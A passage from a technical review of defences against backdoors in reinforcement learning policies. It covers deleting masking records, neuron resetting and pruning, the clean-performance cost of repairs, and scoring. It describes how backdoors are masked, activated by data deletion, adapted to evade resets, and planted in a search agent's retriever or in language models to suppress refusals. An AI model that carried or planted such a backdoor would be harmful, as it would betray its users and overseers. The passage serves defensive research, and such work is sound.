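The average loss rose from 10.1 to 33.5 per cent of the clean return. Deleting clean records raised the loss only slightly in two configurations and lowered it in the other four. The increase in average loss therefore seems to come from losing the masking records, not from retraining on a smaller dataset.

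Wang and colleagues acknowledge some awkward cases that are obscured by the average. With IQL, the Hopper backdoor was poorly concealed, because the trigger already reduced the return by 26 per cent before any deletion. The clean return fell by 775 points after deletion, which makes the loss from the trigger look larger as a percentage. Dividing the losses before and after deletion by the original clean return gives a rise of about 5 percentage points instead of the reported 13.3.

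Walker2D with BCQ shows the largest relative rise, 39.2 points, but its triggered return barely changed. Most of the rise comes from a much better clean return. Leaving this configuration out reduces the average to 20.2 points.

Wang and colleagues chose the amounts of poison separately for each configuration, so the results don't show that the same amounts would work across configurations. The attack also works only if the data provider lets a contributor delete one batch and keep another, because deleting everything from that contributor would remove the backdoor records too.

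An approximate method also activated the backdoor. In three configurations, Wang and colleagues replaced retraining with TrajDeleter.

| Task and algorithm | Rise in relative loss, TrajDeleter | Rise, retraining | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 14.4 points | 20.9 points | 69% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 20.7 points | 26.0 points | 80% |
| Walker2D, BCQ | 35.7 points | 39.2 points | 91% |

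They suggest that TrajDeleter doesn't remove all the influence of the masking records, which would explain the weaker effect. If so, more complete deletion makes this attack stronger. The deletion works as intended, since a policy never trained on the masking records would be an ordinary backdoored policy.

*Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, demonstrated the same vulnerability in image classifiers before the work on policies. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), by Zhao, Li and colleagues, deleting 250 masking images raised the attack success rate from 9–14 per cent to 87–89 per cent, with both exact and approximate deletion.

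### Testing before and after each deletion

Anyone who deletes training data, even for reasons unrelated to security, should measure the triggered return before and after. Wang and colleagues suggest such audits but did not test them as a defence. The clean return has to be measured too, because a change in clean play can look like a change in the backdoor, as in Walker2D with BCQ.

The test should also vary how the trigger appears. Before deletion, the Walker2D policy trained with TD3+BC lost only 4 per cent of its return when the trigger appeared in a single burst, but 52 per cent when it appeared once every 10 steps. A test with both patterns would have exposed the backdoor at that stage.

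Deleting the poisoned data is harder if the defender has not reconstructed the trigger. Methods that reconstruct a trigger from the policy's behaviour need the policy to respond to it, and a policy with a well-masked backdoor hardly does. The defender should repeat the search after each deletion, because the deletion may have removed data that masked the backdoor. If the search then finds a trigger, the defender can delete every remaining trajectory that contains it, including those with normal actions, before retraining.

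## Resetting and pruning the neurons a trigger uses

A defender who has the policy but not its training data can look for the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor and erase them. This approach treats the backdoor as a shortcut. In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues describe it as one or a few short paths from the trigger to the attacker's action, made of neurons that become active when the trigger appears.

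*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) uses this idea to define a backdoored classifier as one containing a small group of neurons that produce the attacker's label when activated, and that some small trigger activates.

Two studies found signs of such shortcuts in policies. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained a backdoored policy to cross a grid of lava, with a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares as the trigger. They compared the activity of 256 neurons in 3,219 observations with the trigger and 3,682 with the goal in view. The activity differed significantly, most clearly in particular neurons. But the two sets of observations differ in more than the trigger, so a policy without a backdoor might show some of the same differences. Ma, Lin and colleagues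 (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, found that backdoor attacks greatly enlarged a few weights in a policy's second layer.

### Four rules for choosing neurons

Fine-pruning, introduced for image classifiers in 2018, removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, on the assumption that neurons reserved for the trigger are inactive when it is absent. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a version that does not require the defender to restore the trigger. The defender ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data, prunes as many of the lowest as possible without losing more than 2.5 per cent of clean performance, and fine-tunes the rest on 1,000 clean samples.

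BIRD does need one. It picks the neurons with the highest activation when the restored trigger is present.

Another rule selects the neurons that change most when the network unlearns its ordinary task. Min and colleagues train on a few clean images by gradient ascent until the classifier does little better than guessing. They note which last-layer neurons changed abnormally, reload the original weights, and reset those neurons. Retraining then pushes those neurons' weights away from their old direction.

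Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use the same ascent but expect the opposite result, that clean images will mostly disrupt the neurons for the ordinary task and leave the backdoor neurons alone. They then let the network recover by adjusting only a multiplier, between 0 and 1, on each filter (a group of weights that detects one pattern across an image). They prune the filters whose multipliers fall close to zero, because these are probably part of the backdoor.

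These two expectations may be compatible, because the methods examine different layers. A hidden neuron that responds only to the trigger receives no gradient from clean images. In Min and colleagues' worked example, however, the last layer has ten neurons, one for each label. Li and colleagues found that after ascent, a backdoored network tends to give the attacker's label to every image, which suggests that the output for that label changes a lot. If the same thing happened in a policy, Min and colleagues' rule would point to the output for the attacker's action, which the policy also needs in ordinary play.

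Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, compute the loss on triggered images with their correct labels and prune the filter whose weights have the largest average gradient. They repeat this until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit or the loss stops improving, then fine-tune on clean and triggered images. Applying this rule to a policy would require the correct action for each triggered state, which the defender would first have to find, as for imitation learning.

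### An example with four neurons

Suppose the policy in the one-state game has four hidden neurons and the restored trigger matches the true one exactly. The policy's score for moving up is the sum of each neuron's activity times its outgoing weight. As before, the score is 2.2 on the clean screen and −4.6 on the patched one.

| Neuron | Activity, clean | Activity, patched | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
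| A | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| C | 1 | 3 | −0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | −6.0 |

Neuron A responds only to a fast ball, which doesn't appear in the defender's sample. Each rule picks a different neuron:

- A is the quietest on the clean screen.
- C is the most active under the trigger.
- B changes most when the policy unlearns clean play, if the defender measures outgoing weights. Each outgoing weight changes in proportion to the neuron's activity on the clean screen.
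- D has the largest gradient of the unlearning loss. For neurons active on the patched screen, the gradient on the incoming weights is proportional to the size of the outgoing weight.

The next table shows how often the policy moves up after the defender removes one neuron and does nothing else.

| Neuron removed | Up, clean screen | Up, patched screen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% |
| A | 90% | 1% |
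| B | 21% | 0.03% |
| C | 95% | 8% |
| D | 94% | 80% |

D is the right neuron to remove. Fine-pruning would remove it right after A, because D is the second least active neuron and removing A does no harm on this screen. Losing A would do harm only when a fast ball arrived.

Resetting C does little by itself, but it helps any retraining that follows. The average policy-gradient update is about seven times as large when the policy moves up 8 per cent of the time as when it moves up 1 per cent, so even a poorly chosen reset can shorten the slow start of trigger retraining.

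A better rule for this network would multiply each neuron's change in activity by its outgoing weight. The trigger lowers the score by 6.8 points, of which D accounts for 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and C for 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. In a deeper network this sum would not be exact, because a neuron also affects the score through later layers.

### How BIRD resets and retrains a policy

Chen and colleagues repair a policy in three steps:

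1. Add the restored trigger to the policy's observations and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Set the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero. The exact number depends on how well the first few rounds of retraining go for that policy.
3. Carry out trigger retraining on the whole network, adding the restored trigger periodically and applying a KL constraint on the states left clean. (The bound offered to justify this constraint has the same flaw as SHINE's.)

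Retraining updates every weight, not just those of the reset neurons, so that the policy has enough capacity to learn to play with the trigger present.

Chen and colleagues introduced the reset because policies retrained with the restored trigger alone learned to cope with that trigger but still failed with the true one. Adding random noise to the restored trigger during training helped only when the two triggers were already very similar. They suspected that the two triggers could look different and still cause similar actions through some of the same neurons, and that erasing those neurons would weaken the response to both.

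The earlier example of a neuron with a threshold shows how this could work. Retraining with a restored trigger of similarity 0.6 mostly raised the neuron's threshold, which left 80 per cent of the response to the true trigger. Setting the neuron's outgoing weight to zero removes the whole response. But the defender can find the neuron only if the restored trigger activates it, and a restored trigger of similarity 0.4 doesn't.

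Chen and colleagues compared the neurons most active under the restored trigger with those most active under the true trigger and found a large overlap. Some neurons are highly active on almost any screen, which weakens this evidence. Neuron B in the four-neuron example would appear in both lists even though it has no part in the backdoor. Comparing both lists with the neurons most active on clean screens would show how much of the overlap is due to the triggers.

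### Results with the true trigger

Chen and colleagues tested the repair on the patch triggers of *TrojDRL*, the opponent behaviour used as a trigger in *BACKDOORL*, and an attack on teams of agents in StarCraft. As in their test of clean fine-tuning, they used five policies per setting and 1,000 games, with the true trigger on every state. They repaired the policies using only the restored trigger. Results are points for the four Atari games and win rates for the rest.

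| Task | Triggered return, before | Triggered return, after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8.0 | 269 | 90% |
| Space Invaders | 19 | 543 | 89% |
| Q*bert | 150 | 12,694 | 94% |
| Seaquest | 146 | 1,686 | 98% |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 6.5% | 70.9% | 95% |
| StarCraft (COMA) | 1.3% | 90.7% | 97% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5% | 46.7% | 83% |
| Sumo | 11.2% | 25.1% | 79% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 22.5% | 43.1% | 76% |

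These gains are large compared with those from clean fine-tuning, which recovered less than 1 per cent in the Atari games. An existing defence that filters observations and leaves the policy unchanged recovered between 45 and 52 per cent in those games.

Recovery was lowest in the three games where the trigger is something the opponent does, perhaps because the victim has to keep playing after the trigger ends and may need responses it never learned in ordinary play.

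The repair also worked against other attacks in Space Invaders. Chen and colleagues tested it on circular, triangular and larger patches, and on attacks that poisoned 20 or 40 per cent of training states instead of 10. Triggered returns after the repair ranged from 428, with 40 per cent poisoning, to 629.

### What the reset adds

To test the reset, Chen and colleagues retrained the same policies with the same objective but without resetting the neurons. In StarCraft with COMA, the win rate under the true trigger was 6.7 per cent without the reset and 90.7 per cent with it. In You Shall Not Pass, it was 29.5 per cent without the reset and 46.7 per cent with it. Leaving out the reset lowered the recovery rate from 97 to 6 per cent in StarCraft and from 83 to 36 per cent in You Shall Not Pass.

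They also ran this comparison in Q\*bert, but the paper gives the result without the reset as "0.0%", although Q\*bert is scored in points. A score of zero would be worse than the 150 points before any repair. The "0.0%" could be a misprint or the result of a complete collapse in training, so the other two games are safer evidence.

In the SHINE experiments, direct retraining with the true trigger present recovered 78 per cent in StarCraft with COMA, without any reset. The contrast fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that the reset makes up for an inexact trigger. But the backdoor in the SHINE experiment was much milder, which may also have made it easier to remove.

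The ablation shows that resetting neurons helped, but not that it had to be these neurons. Resetting any 20 highly active neurons might disturb the backdoored policy enough to make it try other actions, which trigger retraining needs in order to start working. Resetting 20 randomly chosen neurons, or the 20 most active on clean screens, would show whether the choice of neurons matters. Chen and colleagues report that small changes in the number of reset neurons make little difference.

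### An attack adapted to the reset

An attacker who knows about the reset could try to avoid very active neurons. Chen and colleagues simulated this in Space Invaders by training five backdoored policies with a penalty on large weights, which discourages very high activations. The repair raised the average triggered return from 170 to 512. This is a recovery rate of 83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the ordinary attack.

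The adaptation helped the attacker little and made the backdoor much weaker. The ordinary backdoor had reduced the triggered return to 19 before the repair. But the test was mild, because BIRD ranks neurons against one another and has no fixed cut-off for high activation. If the penalty reduces all activations by a similar factor, the ranking hardly changes and the defender still resets the same neurons.

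### Resetting compared with pruning

Resetting and pruning both start by silencing neurons, but only reset neurons can learn again, so pruning permanently reduces the network's capacity. This matters if the chosen neurons also help with ordinary play. In a layer of 256 neurons, like the one Vyas and colleagues studied, 30 neurons are about 12 per cent.

Whether a neuron can learn again after a reset to zero depends on which weights the defender resets. If a neuron outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive, setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero blocks every gradient, just as a neuron that is active only on the trigger receives no gradient during clean fine-tuning. Further training cannot change the neuron, so the reset has the same effect as pruning. The defender can avoid this by giving the neuron new random incoming weights and setting only its outgoing weights to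 zero. The neuron then has no immediate effect on the policy, but training can put it to use. BIRD's main text says only that the selected neurons' values become zero, so it is unclear how much capacity its reset returns.

Pruning can work very well on image classifiers. Li and colleagues removed 41 neurons from one backdoored network, and the attack success rate fell from 100 to 0.20 per cent without a significant loss of clean accuracy. Their method outperformed the leading earlier pruning method against 9 of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. Dunnett and colleagues used as few as two images per class and got results competitive with the best existing methods against three of four attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) describes a method that learns which parts to remove by testing the network both without the suspected backdoor parts and with only those parts.

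Evidence from policies is scarce. In January 2025, *UNIDOOR* called pruning as a defence against reinforcement learning backdoors "unexplored", and no one seems to have published a test of pruning on a backdoored reinforcement learning policy since then.

The closest test, in *State Backdoor* (2026), used robot policies trained by imitation, with the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. Pruning up to 10 per cent of the network left the attack success rate above 90 per cent, while success on ordinary tasks declined. The paper calls this fine-pruning but describes removing neurons with large weights, whereas the original method removes neurons that activate little on clean inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the original method would perform on a policy.

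Another test concerns a search agent, a language model that answers questions by repeatedly looking up documents. Xu, Hua and Xiao (*Backdoor in the Loop*, September 2026) put a backdoor in the agent's retriever, the separate network that chooses which documents the agent sees. When a question contained the trigger word, the retriever returned unhelpful documents. To repair the retriever, they pruned the smallest 30 per cent of its weights and fine-tuned the rest on 27,500 clean examples.

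On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the agent's answer score with the trigger was 25.6 before the repair and 25.5 after it. Without the trigger, the repaired agent scored 54.2. On TriviaQA, it still scored 24.1 points lower with the trigger than without it. Clean fine-tuning alone gave nearly the same triggered scores, so the pruning had no measurable benefit. The pruning rule removes the smallest weights first, and these may be unrelated to the trigger. If a backdoor greatly enlarges a few weights, as Ma and colleagues found in policies, the rule would remove those weights last.

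### What cutting neurons does to a policy

Resets are also used in reinforcement learning to keep networks able to learn. Over a long training run, networks gradually lose this ability, and some neurons become almost inactive, or dormant. A method called ReDo periodically resets the most dormant neurons in each layer. Ma and colleagues found that ReDo and six other methods with the same purpose had a negligible effect on performance in ordinary training. Resetting dormant neurons therefore seems to do little harm to performance as long as the policy keeps training.

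Ma and colleagues then tested these methods against backdoors, using four attacks and 47 combinations of trigger and target action. ReDo slightly weakened the backdoors. Ma and colleagues suggest that some of the neurons it reset were dormant in the ordinary task because they belonged to the backdoor.

But these resets were done while the attacker was still implanting the backdoor, so training on the poisoned reward could rebuild whatever a reset erased. A defender who resets the same neurons and then retrains on the actual reward should do better. Resetting before the poisoned training ends can also free neurons for a new backdoor.

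Weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight, had a stronger effect. When the attacker started from a policy that was already well trained, clipping reduced the attack success rate by an average of 17 per cent but also reduced performance on the main task by 20 per cent. Ma and colleagues explain that ordinary play relies on many weights working together, while a backdoor needs only a few and can quickly form again. Needing so few weights also makes a backdoor easy to break.

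For a policy with one hidden layer, a theorem in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* gives an upper bound on the return lost by pruning the neurons on one path. One part of the bound depends on how the environment moves between states, and the other depends on the weights removed. A defender can't tell from the network alone how much return pruning will lose, since the same small change in action may matter more in some environments than in others.

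*PruneCheck* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested how pruning affects eight robot policies without backdoors. In these policies, 24 connections carry information from an image-and-language network to the part that chooses movements. Keeping one well-chosen connection and removing the other 23 changed the success rate by between −2.0 and +3.3 percentage points, over 150 episodes per policy. None of these changes was statistically significant.

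Choosing the connection with a published pruning score had very different results. The score measures how much each layer changes its input and can be computed without running the robot. On six of the eight policies, the connection chosen this way was not enough by itself. On one set of tasks, success fell from 100 per cent to zero.

Low activity was also an unreliable sign that a connection was unimportant. In two policies, the connection that sufficed had a learned multiplier of less than 0.005, below Tran and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 for counting a connection as open. Removing it along with the other 23 lowered success by more than 70 points. These experiments removed connections, not individual neurons, but they give good reason to distrust any rule that treats components with low activity as useless.

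An average success rate can hide damage to performance on particular tasks. One pruned policy completed 14 of 15 attempts at one task and none at four others. Tran and colleagues therefore test each proposed cut by running the original and pruned policies from the same starting positions, which takes 6 to 9 hours per policy on one graphics processor. A defender removing a backdoor could run the same comparison twice, once on clean observations and once with the restored trigger.

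### Neurons that serve both the task and the trigger

The main objection to all these methods is that a backdoor may not use separate neurons. If the same neurons produce both ordinary play and the response to the trigger, pruning them damages both, while pruning only other neurons leaves the backdoor in place.

Some evidence suggests that a backdoor and the main task use separate neurons. Ma and colleagues found that the neurons most strongly tied to a backdoor tended to matter little for the main task. In one typical policy, the gradients for the triggered state were also nearly at right angles to those for ordinary states, so training on one barely affected the other. Li and colleagues removed a backdoor by altering 41 neurons, which also suggests that the neurons are separate.

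Fine-pruning has failed against several backdoors in classifiers for the opposite reason. In *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), the attacker changes training examples but leaves their labels correct. The network learns the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean examples, so there are no idle neurons to prune. Pruning that lowered accuracy by up to 4 points did not reliably reduce the attack success rate. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports a similar failure in an image classifier. Pruning 644 neurons, or 3.5 per cent of those eligible, reduced clean accuracy from 78.9 to 74.4 per cent without removing the backdoor.

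Pruning results can differ between backdoors even within the same kind of network. *BadPatches* (2025) tested fine-pruning on an image classifier that sends different parts of an image to different subnetworks. Fine-pruning cut the attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 3.8 per cent, but a backdoor designed around the network's routing still succeeded 31.4 per cent of the time. *ToxScreen* (2026) pruned whole parts of language models. A backdoor that stops a model from refusing requests disappeared before the model's general ability did. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of the model's answers was at least as spread out through the network as general ability, and pruning sometimes made it stronger.

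Some backdoors use isolated neurons and others share weights with the main task, and the way a policy was trained may determine which. Ma and colleagues found that some common training methods, including weight decay and the normalisation of each layer's activity, bring the gradients for triggered and ordinary states closer together. The backdoor then spreads over more weights and shares more of them with the main task. Weight decay can slowly weaken an isolated backdoor during clean fine-tuning, but using it while the attacker implants the backdoor may leave the defender with fewer isolated neurons to remove.

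Resetting works better than pruning on shared neurons because retraining can rebuild their ordinary function, guided in BIRD by a KL constraint. The adapted attack in Space Invaders gives some indirect support for this. It penalises large weights, much as weight decay does, and so may have made the backdoor share more neurons with the main task. The repair still recovered 83 per cent of the lost return. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure this sharing, and the attack may simply have produced a weaker backdoor.

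## What each repair costs in clean performance

Retraining, relabelling and resetting all change weights that ordinary play also uses, so each of them can make a policy worse at its task. In Space Invaders, for example, BIRD lowered the clean return from 610 to 529 while raising the triggered return from 19 to 543:

clean cost = (610 − 529) ÷ 610 = 13 per cent

recovery rate = (543 − 19) ÷ (610 − 19) = 89 per cent

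The table applies these formulas to the main results in *BIRD* and *SHINE*. Each cell gives the clean cost and then the recovery rate, both as percentages. A negative clean cost means the policy played better after the repair. Results for the first three methods come from *BIRD* (Chen and colleagues), and those for the last two come from *SHINE* (Yuan and colleagues). State projection is included as a useful comparison, although it filters the observations and doesn't repair the policy.

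| Task | Clean fine-tuning | State projection | BIRD | Direct retraining | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | – | – | – | 58 / 6 | −8 / 107 |
| Breakout | −6 / 1 | 52 / 46 | −7 / 90 | 2 / 67 | −14 / 206 |
| Space Invaders | −1 / 0 | 61 / 52 | 13 / 89 | −6 / 92 | −22 / 126 |
| Q\*bert | 2 / 0 | 63 / 45 | 1 / 94 | – | – |
| Seaquest | −4 / 1 | 46 / 45 | −1 / 98 | – | – |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 1 / 0 | – | 6 / 95 | 1 / 79 | 0 / 99 |
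| StarCraft (COMA) | 3 / 4 | – | 4 / 97 | −1 / 78 | −1 / 88 |
| You Shall Not Pass | −1 / 5 | – | 9 / 83 | 23 / 31 | 1 / 95 |
| Sumo | −4 / 7 | – | 6 / 79 | 20 / 70 | −14 / 116 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | −2 / −4 | – | 11 / 76 | 2 / 60 | −2 / 101 |

Clean fine-tuning barely lowers clean performance, but it also repairs almost none of the backdoor damage. Super-fine-tuning, a more aggressive variant, badly damaged performance on the main task in *UNIDOOR*. BIRD recovers most of the performance lost to the backdoor but lowers clean performance by up to 13 per cent, while SHINE mostly maintains or raises the clean return. The robot policies in *TMT* lost at most 2.2 points of clean performance.

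Direct retraining did the most damage in Pong, where the clean return fell 58 per cent, from 0.680 to 0.286. That percentage exaggerates the loss because Pong scores can be negative. To match SHINE's scores, Chen and colleagues in *Plan2Cleanse* ended each Pong game at the first point, which is worth +1 or −1. If SHINE's games ended the same way, the share of points the policy won fell from 84 to 64 per cent, which is still a serious loss but only a fifth of the scale from −1 to +1.

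### Which differences exceed the spread

In the Atari games, every change in clean return that *BIRD* reports is smaller than the standard deviation over the five policies. Clean return fell by 81 points in Space Invaders, where the standard deviation was 97 before the repair and 92 after it, and rose by 22 in Breakout, where it was 37 before and 35 after. In the test of an attack adapted to the neuron reset, the clean return of five other Space Invaders policies fell by only 3 per cent, from 582 to 563. The 13 per cent fall in the first five Space Invaders policies could therefore be largely due to chance.

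The evidence that repair lowers clean performance is stronger in the games scored by win rate. BIRD lowered the clean win rate in all five, by between 1.7 and 5.5 points. Only the fall in StarCraft with QMIX, from 74.4 per cent (spread 2.5 points) to 70.2 per cent (spread 1.3 points), is well outside the spreads. But the win rate would be unlikely to fall in all five games if the repair had no effect, and clean fine-tuning of the same policies raised it in three of them.

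*SHINE* reports spreads over three random seeds. Direct retraining lowers clean performance in Pong and You Shall Not Pass by far more than the spread. Its 5.8-point loss in Sumo is less certain because the spread there is 3.6. Its small losses in Breakout, StarCraft with QMIX and Run to Goal are within the spread. SHINE's own gains in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Sumo all exceed the spread.

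SHINE loses less clean performance than BIRD in all seven tasks that the two papers share, but this doesn't show that it is the better method, because the papers ran different tests. *BIRD* put the trigger on every state, while *SHINE* put it on only some. *SHINE* also stopped each game after 2,000 steps, which is why its Breakout policy scored 22 on clean screens and the one in *BIRD* scored 298. The trigger cut the first score by 27 per cent and the second by 97 per cent. The papers also used different policies, kinds of Atari backdoor and retraining environments.

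When Yuan and colleagues put the trigger on every state, SHINE's clean return in Breakout ended at 20.4, about 9 per cent below the unrepaired policy's 22.3 in their main test. In that main test, SHINE raised the clean return by 14 per cent.

### Lost skill can look like a surviving backdoor

A repair that damages general skill gets a low recovery rate even if the trigger no longer has any effect. Splitting the shortfall into two parts shows how much this matters:

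clean before − triggered after = (clean before − clean after) + (clean after − triggered after)

After repair, a policy's triggered performance can fall short of its original clean performance because the policy has lost skill or because the trigger still does harm. In You Shall Not Pass, the triggered win rate after repair with BIRD was 6.1 points below the original clean rate. Lost skill accounted for 4.6 of those points, which were missing even without the trigger, and the trigger accounted for the other 1.5. In Run to Goal, lost skill accounted for 5.5 of 6.6 points. In Space Invaders and both StarCraft settings, the repaired policy did slightly better with the trigger than without it, so the whole shortfall was lost skill.

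Breakout and Q\*bert show the opposite pattern. The repaired Breakout policy scored 320 on clean screens and 269 with the patch, so the trigger still lowered its score by 51 points. More ordinary training might recover lost skill, but removing a remaining response to the trigger requires a better restored trigger or a more thorough reset.

### A wrong trigger also harms clean play

Yuan and colleagues applied the same retraining with triggers restored by other methods, and found that poor restoration can damage normal performance. With Neural Cleanse's trigger, the clean return fell by 80 per cent in Pong, 43 per cent in Breakout and 56 per cent in Space Invaders. With FeatureRE's, it fell by 57 per cent in Pong but did not fall in the other two games. With STRIP's, it fell by 10 per cent in Pong, 12 per cent in StarCraft with QMIX and 17 per cent in StarCraft with COMA.

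If SHINE identifies the wrong trigger, it probably protects the wrong states from change. Masking the wrong part of the screen may also hide something the policy needs, such as the ball.

### Repairing a policy that was never backdoored

A defender who isn't sure whether a policy has a backdoor may repair it anyway. Yuan and colleagues tested how this affects clean performance by running SHINE on policies trained without an attack. The table compares clean returns before and after the repair for these policies and for the backdoored ones.

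| Task | Innocent policy | Backdoored policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.778 → 0.769 | 0.680 → 0.734 |
| Breakout | 27.5 → 26.3 | 22.3 → 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 836 → 838 | 685 → 835 |
| StarCraft (QMIX) | 99.8% → 99.6% | 99.6% → 99.2% |
| StarCraft (COMA) | 96.6% → 97.9% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51.2% → 51.5% | 49.8% → 49.5% |
| Sumo | 35.8% → 35.7% | 29.3% → 33.5% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 54.5% → 53.8% | 52.0% → 52.9% |

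SHINE reduced the clean performance of policies without a backdoor by at most 4.5 per cent, in Breakout, and even that drop is within the spread. Trying it on such a policy therefore seems fairly safe, at least in these games.

The table also helps to explain why SHINE improved clean performance. The large gains occurred only where the backdoored policy had started well below the innocent one, and none of them took it past the innocent policy's score. In Space Invaders, SHINE raised the return from 685 to 835, while the innocent policy scored 836. It looks as if the attack had left these policies weaker at the ordinary game and further training made up the difference, whereas Yuan and colleagues suspect that retraining makes a policy generalise better. If the attack did cause the weakness, a backdoored policy that already played as well as an innocent one would have little to gain.

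SHINE's recovery rate of 206 per cent on Breakout is poor evidence that it removed a backdoor, because the trigger also harmed the innocent policy. It lowered that policy's return from 27.5 to 19.5, a drop of 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the backdoored policy. Most of the harm may have come from an unfamiliar patch on the screen rather than from the backdoor.

BIRD first tests whether the restored trigger sharply lowers a policy's actual return, and repairs the policy only if the trigger does. How much performance policies without a backdoor lose therefore depends on how often the test wrongly flags them.

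### Two comparisons from 2026

*BehaviorGuard* (May 2026) appears to rerun BIRD, SHINE, direct retraining and state projection. Yu and colleagues propose a rival method, so they have an interest in the outcome. A bigger problem is that the clean returns, like the recovery rates for SHINE and direct retraining, follow the originally published figures too closely. The table compares some of these figures.

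| Task and method | Original paper | *BehaviorGuard* | Change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, BIRD | 298 → 320 | 445.3 → 478.2 | +7.4% |
| Space Invaders, BIRD | 610 → 529 | 722.2 → 626.3 | −13.3% |
| Pong, direct retraining | 0.680 → 0.286 | 16.9 → 7.1 | −58% |
| You Shall Not Pass, direct retraining | 49.8% → 38.4% | 48.7% → 37.3% | −11.4 points |
| Sumo, SHINE | 29.3% → 33.5% | 33.0% → 37.2% | +4.2 points |

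In all 27 comparisons with the original papers, across the four methods, the clean return changed by either the same proportion or the same number of points as in the original, apart from rounding. BIRD's recovery rates also agree to within 0.2 of a percentage point in all eight shared tasks. The match holds even where the original changes were smaller than the spread between policies. Rescaling the published results to new starting scores would produce this pattern. Yu and colleagues describe the direct retraining as their own implementation and don't explain the match. Whatever the reason, these figures shouldn't count as a second measurement of how the repairs affect clean return.

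*Plan2Cleanse*, which also proposes a rival method, reports a separate test with new policies. The test showed the trigger on 25 per cent of steps in Pong and 20 per cent in Breakout, and cut Breakout games off at 550 steps. The cells again give clean cost and recovery rate in per cent.

| Method | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 4 / 96 | 13 / 55 |
| State projection | 3 / 97 | 6 / 78 |
| Neural Cleanse | 13 / −7 | 64 / −147 |
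| Plan2Cleanse | 0 / 95 | 0 / 64 |

BIRD lowered the clean return in Breakout from 22.93 to 19.90, whereas the original paper reported a small gain. The repaired policy scored the same with and without the trigger, so the low recovery rate of 55 per cent comes entirely from lost skill. The scores for state projection, including their spread, are also identical in the two conditions. Either the trigger no longer affected play, or the paper reporting these scores lists one measurement twice.

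Shorter training may explain BIRD's weaker result. Chen and colleagues gave it about 50,000 environment steps in Breakout to keep the comparison with their own method fair. Yu and colleagues report using 1,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps each for BIRD, or at most 2 million steps.

### How the TrojAI programme scored repairs

A single score can combine the benefit of a repair with its clean cost. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, used one called fidelity. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, define it as

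fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair scores 1 if it fully removes the backdoor without reducing clean performance. For a model without a backdoor, the programme sets the first factor to 1, so only lost accuracy affects the score. For language models, it uses the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of accuracy.

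Averaging fidelity over backdoored and clean models gives a high score to a method that does nothing. In the language-model round, the average scores imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors. A method that left every model unchanged would score 0 on those 12 and 1 on the other nine, for an average of 0.43. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues show scored 0.52, and the attack still succeeded 66 per cent of the time after that entry's repairs.

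No mitigation round used reinforcement learning agents. The programme's two mitigation datasets contain image classifiers and language models, and it used its four reinforcement learning datasets, which contain 1,912 models in total, for detection. Scoring policies is harder to automate because each environment measures performance differently. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) gives this as the reason its tool for making backdoored models can't compute success measures for reinforcement learning automatically.

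Fidelity would also need changing for policies, because a repair that only causes trigger shifting, replacing one losing action with another, could get a full score. Using the recovery rate as the first factor would avoid this. BIRD in Space Invaders would then score 0.89 × 0.87 = 0.77, and state projection in Breakout would score 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.22. This version penalises lost skill twice, because lost skill also lowers the recovery rate.

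Reese and colleagues write that mitigation always sacrifices some clean accuracy, and that this sacrifice brings no benefit if the model has no backdoor. SHINE's results suggest that policies don't always lose clean performance. Clean return rose slightly in three of the eight cases without a backdoor, perhaps because the policy kept training on its task during the repair.

### Time, experience and failures

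Yu and colleagues timed the defences in four single-agent environments on one GPU. The second column gives the preparation time, and the third gives the time to run 1,000 episodes afterwards.

| Defence | Preparation | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8 min |
| BIRD | 80 min (12 restoring the trigger, 68 retraining) | 13.8 min |
| SHINE | 405 min (288 restoring the trigger, 117 retraining) | 13.6 min |
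| State projection | 56 min | 77 min |
| BehaviorGuard | 19 min | 16.2 min |

In its own paper, SHINE ran on an older processor and took about two and a half times as long. In Yu and colleagues' test, it used 10,000 episodes to prepare, ten times as many as BIRD.

Besides processor time, SHINE needs episodes in which the policy failed, because it learns the trigger from them. With 100 failed and 900 successful Pong games, the repaired policy had a clean return of 0.734 and a return of 0.728 with the trigger present. With 20 failures and 180 successes, those returns were 0.709 and 0.698, so 20 failures are nearly enough. Twenty failures are harmless in a video game, but for a self-driving car they could mean 20 crashes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that triggering the attack even once can be very harmful in critical applications. BIRD avoids this by searching in a trigger-free environment,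 if the defender has one.

### Repairing the policy or guarding it

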